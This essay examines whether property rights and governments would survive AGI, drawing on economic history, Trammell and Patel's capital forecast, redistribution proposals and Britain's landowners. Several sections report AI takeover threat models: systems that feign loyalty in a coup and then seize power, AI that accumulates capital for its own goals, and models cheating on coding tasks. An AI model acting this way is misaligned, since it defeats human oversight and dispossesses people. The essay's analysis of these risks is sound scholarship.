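# Whether property rights and political institutions survive rapid AI-driven change

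## What keeps property and governments in place

A property right is a claim that other people respect or someone enforces. It lets the owner use something, earn from it, sell it and keep others away from it. Political institutions are the constitutions, courts, parliaments and ministries that determine who may make such claims and who may override them. Revolutions and reforms have ended many property rights and governments, while others have survived great economic change almost intact. The prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, raises the question of whether today's would survive, because AGI could change who produces wealth and who can use force.

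Many forecasts and personal plans assume that property rights will last. For example, people buy shares now to live off them after their own work has lost its value, which works only if the shares still entitle them to something then. Economists often build the same assumption into their models, a practice Jan Kulveit criticizes in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). A property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company, and it matters because a state has the force, information and will to enforce it. Assuming that property rights will last therefore means assuming that states will remain able and willing to enforce them. Nobody has yet seen an economy after AGI, so the evidence has to come from earlier upheavals and from theories of why property and governments last.

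### What "survive" can mean

Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, defines property as a right against other people with respect to a thing. A house is mine because other people, including the neighbours and the tax office, have to treat it as mine. Lawyers describe this right as a bundle of rights to use the thing, manage it, take the income from it, sell it and even destroy it. Different people can hold different rights in the bundle, so it helps to distinguish title, the legal claim to an asset, from control, the practical power to decide what happens to it.

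Suppose a family owns a block of flats. They hold title for as long as the land registry lists them as the owners, but a rent freeze during high inflation can wipe out their income while they still hold title. They could also lose control but keep both title and income, if a housing ministry chose the tenants and decided on repairs but forwarded all the rent. Even if the family keeps title, income and control, their share of all wealth may fall because other people's wealth grows faster, which is called dilution.

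*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give citizens along with income. A universal basic income gives citizens money but hardly any say over the machines that produce it, beyond their votes in elections. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state holds shares on everyone's behalf, gives them somewhat more control, and voting shares in each citizen's own name give more still.

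A country can replace its constitution without changing who holds power. Colombia had eight constitutions in the nineteenth century, Peru nine and Bolivia eleven, yet large landowners kept control of farm labour in much of Latin America. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of power. Formal power is what the rules assign, such as a vote or a seat in parliament. Actual power is what a group can do through its wealth, weapons or organization, regardless of the rules. In the paper's model, landowners who lose formal power to voters respond by spending more on lobbying, bribes or paramilitaries, and they can win back part or all of what they lost. A constitution can also stay in force, with elections held on schedule, after the power to make decisions has moved elsewhere.

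### Four supports

What stops a ruler with an army from simply taking everything?

One reason a ruler might not seize everything his subjects own is that he would have less to take next year. A town can tax a bakery every year that the baker keeps baking, but it can seize the ovens only once. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) builds a theory of government on this incentive, starting from the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang. In the 1920s Feng taxed his subjects heavily and used his army to suppress roving bandits, and most of his subjects apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Such a ruler, whom Olson calls a "stationary bandit", takes only part of what people produce, because they would stop producing if he took it all. He keeps other thieves away because their thefts would leave him less to tax. He also pays for public goods when they raise his tax revenue by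 at least as much as he spends. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, he will keep spending on roads or policing until the last dollar spent raises national income by only three dollars.

A ruler's interest in future taxes protects property only if he expects to stay in power long enough to collect them. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to reign for thirty years collects 150 by leaving it alone. A ruler who expects to last only ten years collects 50, so he gains more by seizing it. The owner's usefulness also matters. Rajan and Zingales (2003), in *The Emergence of Strong Property Rights*, argue that property is easier to defend when its owners are the people who use it most productively, and much harder when they only collect rents from owning it.

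A ruler also needs people to carry out his orders. An eviction order, for example, needs a bailiff to enforce it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits this places on governments. If a government badly harms the part of the population its police and soldiers come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. This holds for dictators as much as for elected governments, because both need officials and guards, and most tax collection relies on people paying without police present.

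People mostly respect property without a ruler's involvement. A coat left on a train seat reserves it because each passenger expects the others to honour the coat, and to honour his own next time. An arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to keep to it is a focal point. The philosopher David Hume thought property began this way. In the 1739 passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *David Hume on property as a convention which gradually emerges from society*, respect for possessions grows out of social practice and becomes a right only once people widely accept it.

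Hume compared the convention of property to two people rowing a boat, and Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy 33* set out the payoffs. For each rower, the best outcome is that both row, the worst is to row while the other sits, and sitting falls in between whatever the other does. Each therefore does best to do what they expect the other to do, and if both expect rowing, neither has to be forced. Both rowing and both sitting are stable, and which one occurs depends only on what the rowers expect. Such a convention can last for centuries and then fail quickly once enough people believe that others are about to stop following it.

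Finally, courts and legislatures can block a ruler. In many countries, a city that wants someone's house for a new road has to follow a legal procedure and pay compensation, and the owner can sue if it doesn't. But judges command no troops, so their veto works only if the people who carry out orders heed the court, or if everyone expects a ruler who defies it to lose support. The veto therefore depends largely on the enforcers and the focal point.

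### The commitment problem

Markets need a state that can stop thieves, and Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, adds that they also need one that cannot easily confiscate wealth. These needs conflict because a state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. Its promise not to take it may mean little, and owners who doubt that promise invest less. They want a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because its maker cannot break it or would be worse off for doing so.

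*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives the usual illustration, seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, spent more than their traditional revenues brought in, and Parliament would grant new taxes only on conditions they disliked, so they borrowed under threat. In 1617 James I took nearly £100,000 from London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal, then stopped paying interest too. The Crown did not repay the loan until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety, bankrupting many of them. Suing was little use, since the king paid the judges and could dismiss them. The Crown removed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against it.

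The kings did not protect their reputation as borrowers, even though a ruler who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay. North and Weingast accept that this reason is often sufficient. It fails when a ruler is fighting a war he may not survive, because future loans are then worth little to him and the money in hand is worth a great deal. The same calculation applies in the workshop example, with an owner in place of the creditor.

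The settlement that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which removed James II, let Parliament veto a government default. Parliament represented people with wealth, who stood to lose if the government broke its promises. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit government spending. The Crown could no longer make law alone or dismiss judges at will. In 1694 the subscribers to a large new government loan formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying the Bank interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so defaulting on an old loan would have made it hard for the government to draw on its current one.

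None of this would have helped if the next king could have revoked it. North and Weingast give two reasons why he didn't. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, Charles I and James II, which made the threat to a third believable. Parliament also now voted the Crown enough tax to live on and to fight France, so the king had less reason to steal. Parliament might have begun seizing property itself, but it could spend only on purposes that the Crown proposed, the courts were independent of both, and the royal administration that had once enforced seizures no longer existed. The formal veto grew out of a particular balance of actual power. North and Weingast note that the revolt against Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

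North and Weingast use the loan market to measure how far people believed the new promises.

| Period | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | about £1 million | 6–30%, small short-term loans only |
| 1693–1695 | £8.4 million (1695) | 14% (1693) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–1721 | £54.0 million (1720) | 5% (1721) |
| 1730–1731 | £51.4 million (1730) | 3% (1731) |

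Between 1688 and 1697 the debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national output to about 40 percent. A borrower who wants far more money would normally pay a higher interest rate, so the falling rate suggests that lenders saw less risk. Critics doubt the timing and the cause. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688 and moved together with Dutch rates. *Financial Developments in London* (Sussman, 2022) cites earlier work that found the revolution had no significant effect on real returns to capital. If the critics are right, lenders can take a generation or more to believe even a sound promise, so a government that tries to reassure owners or workers shortly before a rapid change may not be believed in time.

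### What AI could change

All four supports have so far relied on people to produce, enforce and judge. If AI systems and robots generate most output, a government will draw most of its revenue from them and their owners, and will have less financial reason to look after everyone else, as already happens in some oil states. Owners may not be safe either, if AI runs their firms and they only collect the dividends. If machines replace soldiers and officials, a ruler no longer has to worry that people will refuse his orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, adds that strikes might also lose their force. Courts and legislatures would keep their formal power, but their rulings would be binding only if the machines that carry out orders are built to follow the law. Forethought expects pressure to build them that way, and pressure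 from leaders not to. The focal point depends least on people being useful. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value, and Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent this from continuing indefinitely. They compare it to tax compliance, where each rich citizen pays partly because the others fund a legal system that would punish him if he cheated. They also concede that one might want a firmer guarantee than the wealthy holding one another to the arrangement.

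Much depends on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability. It could last months or decades. The case for a fast takeoff is that once AI can do AI research, it helps to build better AI, which does the research faster. Forethought reasons that skills in weapons design, hacking and political strategy might then arrive at about the same time, with one company or government well ahead of the rest. It estimates that if AI systems match the human brain in computing efficiency by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies. Actual power might then shift before any legislature had changed a rule. Fast change could also lead rulers who do not expect to stay in power through it to plan only for the short term, and by Olson's reasoning such rulers gain from expropriation, the taking of property by a state or another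 armed group.

In a slow takeoff, people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms, ministries and armies that each replace people with AI because their rivals are doing so. In their account, the companies that profit use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people and profit further. Kulveit and colleagues fear this would end in disempowerment, where people lose real influence over the economy and the state, possibly while property titles and elections remain. A slow takeoff leaves time to respond while strikes and votes still carry weight, but it is less clear whether people would use that time, since the early stages could look like ordinary prosperity.

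The outcome also depends on what the AI systems are trying to do. Aligned AI reliably does what its makers or overseers intend, but the term doesn't specify whose intentions those are. A system might follow the law, a company's board or one general, and an army of obedient machines strengthens whoever commands it. AI with its own aims poses a different danger. Forethought considers a plotter who stages a coup with systems that only appear loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. Something similar could happen to owners without any violence. Kulveit points out that standard economics assumes profits go to people, who then spend them. If AI systems held capital and spent the returns on their own goals, that assumption would fail, and people's property would be safe only if the AI systems, too, had reason to respect it.

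## The forecast that today's owners will own most of the future economy

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel work out what would happen if property rights lasted. They write that if AI and robots take over all work and governments do not redistribute, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest at that point, or to their heirs. Within that group, it will belong to those who save the most and invest for the longest run. Nobody has to seize anything, because other people's shares of total wealth shrink as the wealth of these savers grows faster.

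The mechanism comes from the French economist Thomas Piketty. His 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* argued that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, so wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks it up. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers, but is probably right about the future, when they may not.

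### Why machines have needed workers

Capital, in economics, is everything productive apart from labour, such as tools, buildings and computers. A carpenter with two hands gets far less from a third hammer than from the first two. Likewise, as owners add capital, each new piece adds less than the one before, and the return on all capital falls. Wages rise because each worker has more equipment to use. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who own the oases in a desert. One owner who digs another well gets richer, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, and their combined income drops.

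Economists call two inputs gross complements if piling up one of them lowers its share of total income, and gross substitutes if doing so raises it. A standard formula makes the difference exact. With K for the amount of capital and L for the amount of labour,

$$\frac{\text{income of capital}}{\text{income of labour}} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\theta}$$

where c is a constant and θ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose capital starts with a third of national income, so that the ratio is 0.5, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If θ is −0.5, the ratio falls to 0.05 and the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, shrinks to about 5 percent. If θ is +0.5, the ratio rises to 5 and the capital share to 83 percent. After a ten-thousandfold increase it would be 98 percent.

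In rich countries, capital's share of income has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent. As capital accumulated, inventors kept the share from collapsing by finding ways for each worker to handle more equipment, which has much the same effect as adding workers. By one measure, the share has recently risen above that range, to 44 percent in American nonfarm businesses.

The evidence that θ has been negative is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among the most advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also mostly try to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the bottleneck. And if capital could already expand output without more workers, each technical advance could have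 permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. Piketty's contrary evidence is that the capital stock and the capital share both dipped in Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century. When the economist Matthew Rognlie reworked those figures in 2014, excluding housing and allowing for depreciation, he found that the two had moved in opposite directions.

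Full automation would change the sign of θ. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute that customers accept, and that capital is abundant. A new robot factory could then run without workers, so building one would barely lower the return on the others, and the capital share would rise towards 1. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages, but their pay as a share of total income would shrink towards zero.

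Partial automation would not leave today's owners with most of the future economy. If some essential step still needed a person, a growing share of spending would go to that step, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, could even increase. The forecast therefore depends on machines doing every essential task, and evidence that AI has taken over most of them is not enough to support it.

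In a later model, the owners of chips and robots gain more in the long run than the owners of AI software. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates the software from the hardware it runs on. Software can spread at once to every available chip, so it stops being scarce, and chips and robots become the bottleneck. The income of AI services may soar for a while, but in the long run its share of output goes to zero and the share of physical capital goes to 100%. An investor who owned part of an AI developer would then keep a lasting claim only to the extent that the developer also owned data centres and robots. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about railways, whose builders and owners captured less of the resulting growth than the people who bought and sold the goods the railways carried.

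### How unequal it could get

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

| What is measured | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public shares | above 0.9 |
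| Income after full automation, if it stabilizes | perhaps 0.95 |

If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the American income figure would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, the same as the wealth figure. The wealth figure is uncertain. Trammell and Patel first printed 0.83 and replaced it after its source report went offline.

However, people own different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually their own homes, and a cheap house is no use for building, powering or transporting robots. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its price is for the building and for being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. Firms should gain much more, and the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of public shares,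 while the bottom half own 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Income inequality would then stop growing, at the 0.95 in the table, if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of income and earned the same return, and if nobody suffered shocks to their wealth. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to differ from person to person, which is enough to start a spiral of rising inequality.

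Suppose two sisters each inherit $100,000, live only on their investments and earn 20 percent a year. The elder saves 90 percent of her income, so her fortune grows by 18 percent a year. The younger saves half, so hers grows by 10 percent. After thirty years the elder has about $14.3 million and the younger about $1.7 million. The younger sister's share of their joint wealth has fallen from 50 to 11 percent, although she is seventeen times richer than when she started and nobody has taken any of her property. She also spends more than her sister for about the first 23 years. In an economy that still needed workers, heavy saving by people like the elder sister would counter this concentration of wealth by lowering returns and raising wages, but full automation removes that effect.

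Returns differ because some investments are open only to wealthy people. Young firms often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Their share has grown partly because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily assess, so small investors will pay less for the firm than a large fund that can investigate it.

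Founders currently limit the power of old money, since much of the wealth in a successful new firm goes to them. They can do this partly because talent is hard to buy: a rich investor may not recognize the best engineer, or may fail to persuade her to take the job. If an AI system could do her work, anyone who paid for the chips could run a copy, so founding a firm would no longer be a way for people without capital to become rich. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a version of the argument in which everyone has about equally good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same return and the distribution of wealth stays roughly the same. That forecast is milder than Trammell and Patel's, in which the gaps keep widening.

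Owners' attitudes to risk would also affect who ends up with the most. Suppose that every year an investment either triples in value or becomes worthless, with equal chances. Staking everything each year gives the highest average result, but the chance of having any money left after ten years is about one in a thousand. Staking a quarter each year makes a fortune grow by about 6 percent a year over the long run, more than any other fixed share would. This is the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, the people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. Trammell and Patel advise a reader who wants to catch up with the richest to take more risk than this, and add that she will probably go bust. So even on their assumptions, most of today's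 shareholders would not be among the people who end up owning nearly everything.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones, on average, for about 75 years, because imported machines made their plentiful labour more productive. After full automation, their incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Oil and minerals would help some of them, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own a large part of the developing world's resources.

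### Taxing capital that can move

Trammell and Patel think governments could redistribute more easily within their own countries after automation than they can today, provided democracy lasts once workers are no longer needed. High taxes now risk discouraging people from working and starting businesses, but after automation neither activity would depend on people. Voters also tend to regard an inherited fortune as less deserved than a salary. But taxing capital would do more harm than it does today, because when growth comes from accumulating machines, a tax that makes people save less slows growth permanently. Trammell and Patel would accept slower growth because they see almost no other way to limit inequality.

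Capital is hard to tax because it can move to another country. A robot factory needs no local workforce, so its owner can put the next one wherever taxes are lowest. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she moves only her new investment, then at a return of 5 percent it takes about a decade before the other country holds twice as much of her capital. At a return of 100 percent it takes a year. The shift is faster when equipment wears out quickly, because its owner has to replace it anyway and can put the replacement in the other country. The chips used for AI lose about 30 percent of their value each year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. Some capital might end up at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

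Large countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens are small. In 2010 the United States ended Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that did not report their American customers. In a fully automated world, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined, and they could then no longer threaten it. Taxing land, which owners cannot move abroad, would not be enough, because a government cannot collect more from natural resources than they earn.

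A worldwide tax would solve the problem, but Trammell and Patel have only faint hope that AI could make one possible by helping governments monitor one another and keep their promises. Governments would need to agree early, before any country has enough to gain from staying out that it would defy the rest.

### What the forecast takes for granted

Trammell and Patel say they aim only to explore what follows if one accepts Piketty's model and believes that AI will bring about an economy driven by capital. Their conclusion is conditional, and most of the dispute is about the conditions. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the unstated ones: humans survive and thrive, they remain the main owners of capital, they can still make sensible investment decisions when AI far outthinks them, and everyone respects private property indefinitely and at any scale.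 Proposals to tax that property also need a government able to collect. Mowshowitz accepts that if all this holds, the conclusion follows almost as a matter of arithmetic.

Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, warns that forecasts of this kind depend on several assumptions, any of which could change the result. If six independent assumptions each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all six would hold only about 26 percent of the time. The assumptions in this forecast are not independent, and some may hold or fail together. For example, a state that can still tax a fortune can probably also protect it, so the chance that all the assumptions hold may be higher than multiplying their separate chances suggests.

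Trammell and Patel's forecast can fail even if every human property title survives, because people may not remain the main owners. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems respect human ownership but control the proceeds of their own work and buy capital with them. AI-owned capital grows faster than human-owned capital, so the human share of the total drifts towards zero. In their equations, AI-owned capital has the same effect on domestic incomes as foreign-owned capital, because in both cases the proceeds leave the population. Inequality among people might even fall, since they would be dividing up the slow-growing remainder. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human owners in general would lose out through this kind of dilution.

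### Would a superintelligence honour shares?

Other critics doubt that today's property titles would survive at all. *On Owning Galaxies*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons or galaxies. It argues that property rights hold only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. Similarly, a chief executive whose superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) obeyed him alone would be unlikely to resign because the board pointed out its legal right to dismiss him. Even a superintelligence that honoured contracts to the letter could persuade people to sign everything away.

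The post also considers a world with many AI systems. They might respect one another's property, as countries often do, because fighting would leave them worse off, but the arrangement would not include people. A benevolent AI might not help the shareholders either. If it cared about everyone, it would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

Scott Alexander, whom the post names as perhaps one of the people it criticizes, replied in the comments. He agrees that if AI is not aligned, nobody gets anything. AI that pursues the moral good might redistribute everything, but he thinks it would be very hard to build, and companies are not trying to build it. He defends a third possibility, in which AI follows its specification in the spirit its makers intended. A specification is a document that sets out how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's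 Model Spec. Alexander expects future versions to keep requiring AI to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which would later include the government.

He expects little time to change this approach between AI that works like a good remote employee and superintelligence, and he thinks the existing order survives partly because "nobody has time to change it". Officials would then ask law-abiding AI for advice, and the new order would grow out of the old one, perhaps with money still in use. The people in charge would mostly be rich and attached to the present system. A revolution would also be as hard to organize during the AI transition as at any other time.

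Other commenters doubt that AI will follow a specification that closely. One notes that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they have not absorbed the rules they seem to follow. Alexander answers that he was describing what AI companies aim at, and that if people survive, it may be because they kept trying to align AI this way and succeeded. The post's author objects that the specification was written for chatbots that answer requests, that it gives little guidance on how a system should behave once it could take over, and that training on it may not give the system the goal of complying. These objections cast doubt on whether any AI will defend the present legal order, so shareholders have at least as much reason to worry about them as anyone else.

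The Aztec comparison holds only if a superintelligence resembles a foreign army. A system that reliably followed national law would be more like a bailiff enforcing the owner's rights. The two sides therefore disagree more about alignment than about property. *On Owning Galaxies* treats AI that takes everything for itself as the likely result, whereas Alexander presents the survival of property as one of several possibilities, without claiming it is the default.

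His argument from speed is also limited because a seizure can be quick, even when there is no time for slow remedies such as a new constitution or a carefully drafted tax code. By Olson's reasoning, a ruler who expects to lose power soon has more to gain from taking property at once. Alexander argues that a company head could not easily have a model retrained to obey him alone, because it would probably take months and would involve many people who might object or report him. But a government trying to seize property would face different obstacles. Speed also protects the existing order only while the transition lasts. In the example of the two sisters, dilution took decades, and Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on courts and registries working for even longer.

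Shareholders might lose control even if they kept their money. Another commenter asks about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, a small Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders controls the AI, which the commenter sees as a new ruling class displacing the shareholders. Alexander replies that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could not take over without the cooperation of at least part of the existing system, namely the government and business leaders on the committee, some of whom might be OpenAI's biggest shareholders. Alexander also reads the ending as implying that wealth continues to exist. But even the richest tycoons in it, who keep their ownership and income, rank below the few people who direct the AI.

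### Redistribution by law

AI that obeys national law would protect owners from thieves, but it would also help the state tax those owners. Alexander's argument, if it is right, is therefore a reason to expect that the legal procedures for changing who owns what will survive, but not that today's distribution of wealth will. Laws can change against owners' wishes. Landowners in much of the West could once use an entail to keep an estate in the family by forbidding their heirs to sell it. Most Western countries abolished entails one to two centuries ago, as Trammell and Patel note, although an entail was the kind of device a dynasty needs to hold on to its wealth. Mowshowitz expects that if voters really kept control while inequality grew extreme, they would tax or confiscate the largest fortunes.

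Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose taxing consumption first, once AI has displaced human labour and wage taxes raise little. That stops working if AI systems come to produce most of what has value and also use much of it themselves, because human consumption is then too small a share of the economy. At that stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems. They treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch when a larger catch this year leaves fewer to breed. The best rate therefore depends on how far people discount the future.

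A consumption tax would also do nothing to spread ownership. In a later note, Trammell and Patel observe that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But capital could still concentrate completely in a few hands, so citizens would have an income but no control over the machines that produced it. To spread control, they want to tax capital itself at rates that rise with wealth, and to tax large inheritances while subsidizing small ones. Mowshowitz doubts that a heavy tax on capital would be as harmless as it sounds, because even if robots work as hard as before, the people or AI systems directing them will use them for different things.

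Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in one model. A universal basic income, an equal cash payment to everyone, leaves the gap between any two people unchanged, so its effect depends on who pays for it. Suppose one person in ten earns $1 million from capital and the other nine earn nothing. A 50 percent tax on that income, shared equally, gives the owner $550,000 and everyone else $50,000, which halves the gap. A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, could do more at first, because ownership of AI is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. Its effect would fade as software's share of income fell. Taxes on chips, robots and other physical capital would keep working, as long as the payments grew with income from capital.

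Another option is universal basic capital, which gives each citizen shares instead of cash. Growiec and colleagues think people must not be able to transfer these shares, since some would otherwise sell them and inequality would return. The shares grow in value with the economy without any new vote, whereas owners who fund a basic income have a reason to lobby for it to grow more slowly than their profits. Shares also work as insurance, since they pay little if AI disappoints, but people can then still live on their wages. The comparison leaves out the case in which AI takes over and ignores human property, since no policy would matter then.

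Citizens who own shares also keep their dividends if a company moves abroad, as Trammell and Ho point out, and the same is true of a state fund. This deals with part of the problem of capital flight, but owners could still move their money before the scheme began. One proposal in Growiec and colleagues' survey therefore bases each company's contribution on its sales in the country, which it cannot relocate without giving up customers. Trammell and Ho also describe an extreme version in which citizens own the machines themselves rather than shares, and each machine has a switch that can shut it down. Citizens could then withdraw their machines much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho concede that putting such switches in critical infrastructure would be very dangerous if done badly, and they offer the idea mainly to show how far citizens' control could go.

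Since nobody knows how much work AI will replace, other researchers look for policies that would do reasonably well in many futures. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, assess eleven policies by how much they would empower citizens and support welfare, how well they would hold up across scenarios, and how feasible they are. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title assesses twenty-four interventions in scenarios ranging from a mild disruption of the job market to a world almost without work. It recommends starting from a negative income tax, which pays money to people whose income falls below a set level. If the level were $20,000 and the rate 50 percent, someone with no income would receive $10,000 and someone earning $10,000 would receive $5,000. The payments grow automatically as people lose wages, so a government does not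 have to predict when that will happen. A negative income tax alone does not make people owners, though. The paper's ratings also came from an automated multi-agent method, which makes them weaker evidence than a trial with real households.

Some of the companies whose shares appear in these forecasts also expect redistribution. According to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*, OpenAI has proposed that major economies rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing corporations and capital gains, with targeted measures on lasting profits from AI. A public proposal is easy for a company to make and does not show that OpenAI would accept a particular bill, but it does suggest that investors should not count on keeping the whole return.

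A very high tax can feel to an owner much like a seizure, because a 90 percent tax on income from capital leaves the title in place but takes most of what it was worth. Mowshowitz calls taxing wealth "the central 'nice' case of not respecting private property". But a lawful tax applies to everyone in the same position, owners can challenge it in court, and a later parliament can repeal it. A person who loses a factory to an armed group has none of those protections. Shares handed out to every citizen are also property, so they would be safe only if the institutions that issued them kept enforcing the claims of people whose work was no longer needed.

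## Britain's landowners during industrialization

Britain's great landowners kept their legal titles throughout the Industrial Revolution. No government seized the big estates in England, Scotland or Wales between 1780 and 1945, and the courts kept enforcing leases and wills. But over those years the landowners went from governing the country to being one rich group among several. Beren Millidge uses their decline as a model of what would happen to human owners if AI did most of the work.

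In the nineteenth century about 7,000 families, from minor gentry with 1,000 acres to dukes with more than 30,000, owned most of Britain's farmland. Many also owned mines and town property. Their relatives filled both houses of Parliament and the upper ranks of the army, the Church and the civil service.

### Rents in a growing economy

*Class Structure and Inequality during the Industrial Revolution* (Allen, 2017) estimates what each class earned by reworking five surveys of English society made between 1688 and 1867. Allen's landed class includes the aristocracy, the gentry, and the clergy and university teachers supported by land. It never exceeded 2 percent of the population. Its farm rents fell from 16 percent of national income in 1688 to 5 percent in 1867. Over the same period, capital's share rose from 18.8 to 38.6 percent, mostly at the expense of land.

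Britain's landed classes grew richer during industrialization, but their share of national income fell because the rest of the economy grew faster than their rents. Allen measures living standards in baskets, each holding enough oatmeal, fuel and other necessities to keep one person alive for a year. A member of the landed classes could buy 30 baskets in 1688, about 50 in 1798 and 51 in 1867, while the number a member of a worker's family could buy rose from about three to six.

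Most of the gains from faster growth went to merchants, manufacturers, bankers and professionals. Their average income rose from £145 a year in 1759 to £525 in 1798, and by 1867 they lived slightly better than the landed classes and outnumbered them several times over. However, Allen's figures for 1867 count only farm rents as landed income. Landed families by then also earned a good deal from town property and shares, so their true share of national income must have been above 5 percent.

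Farmland became a smaller share of Britain's wealth because farming became a smaller share of its economy. Agriculture produced 46 percent of England's output in 1688 and 15 percent in 1867. Around 1700, farmland was worth four to five years of national income, well over half of national wealth. Today it is worth almost nothing by comparison, although Britain's total wealth is again about as large relative to income as it was then. Houses, offices, machines and patents have replaced farmland in that total.

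### Votes, taxes and sales

The landowners held on to the government much longer than they held on to their share of income. The history blog *Did political establishment change* (2011) counts 217 baronets and sons of peers among the MPs of 1833, about a third of the House of Commons, and 170 in 1880. A century after the first cotton mills, landed families were still choosing ministers mostly from among themselves. Of the 103 men who sat in cabinet between 1830 and 1868, 68 were major landowners.

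Parliament meanwhile widened the vote in steps. According to Modern History Review, the Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 366,000 to 650,000, about 18 percent of men, and the Act of 1867 doubled it. *Parliament and Opinion since 1832* puts the electorate at about five million after a third Act in 1884. LSE's *History of General Elections* reports that about 40 percent of men and all women still had no vote. Nearly all men gained the vote in 1918, along with most women over 30, and younger women followed in 1928.

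Extending the vote did not by itself remove landowners from power. *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy* (Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle, 2014) found that the 1867 Reform Act had no causal effect on the aristocracy's role in politics. One reason may be that some voters had little real choice. A late amendment to the 1832 Reform Act had given the vote to tenants whom a landlord could evict at will, and they usually voted as he told them. He could check how they voted because voting was public until 1872. The secret ballot introduced that year weakened landlords' hold, and in 1885 Parliament redrew the constituencies, which broke up many of the local followings that families had passed from father to son.

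The House of Lords could still veto laws, but its use of the veto was limited because the government could threaten to create enough new peers to outvote the existing ones. The Lords gave way to this threat on reform in 1832. In 1909 they rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes. The government fought two elections over the issue, threatened again to create peers, and obtained the Parliament Act of 1911, which stopped the Lords from blocking money bills and let them delay most other bills for only about two years.

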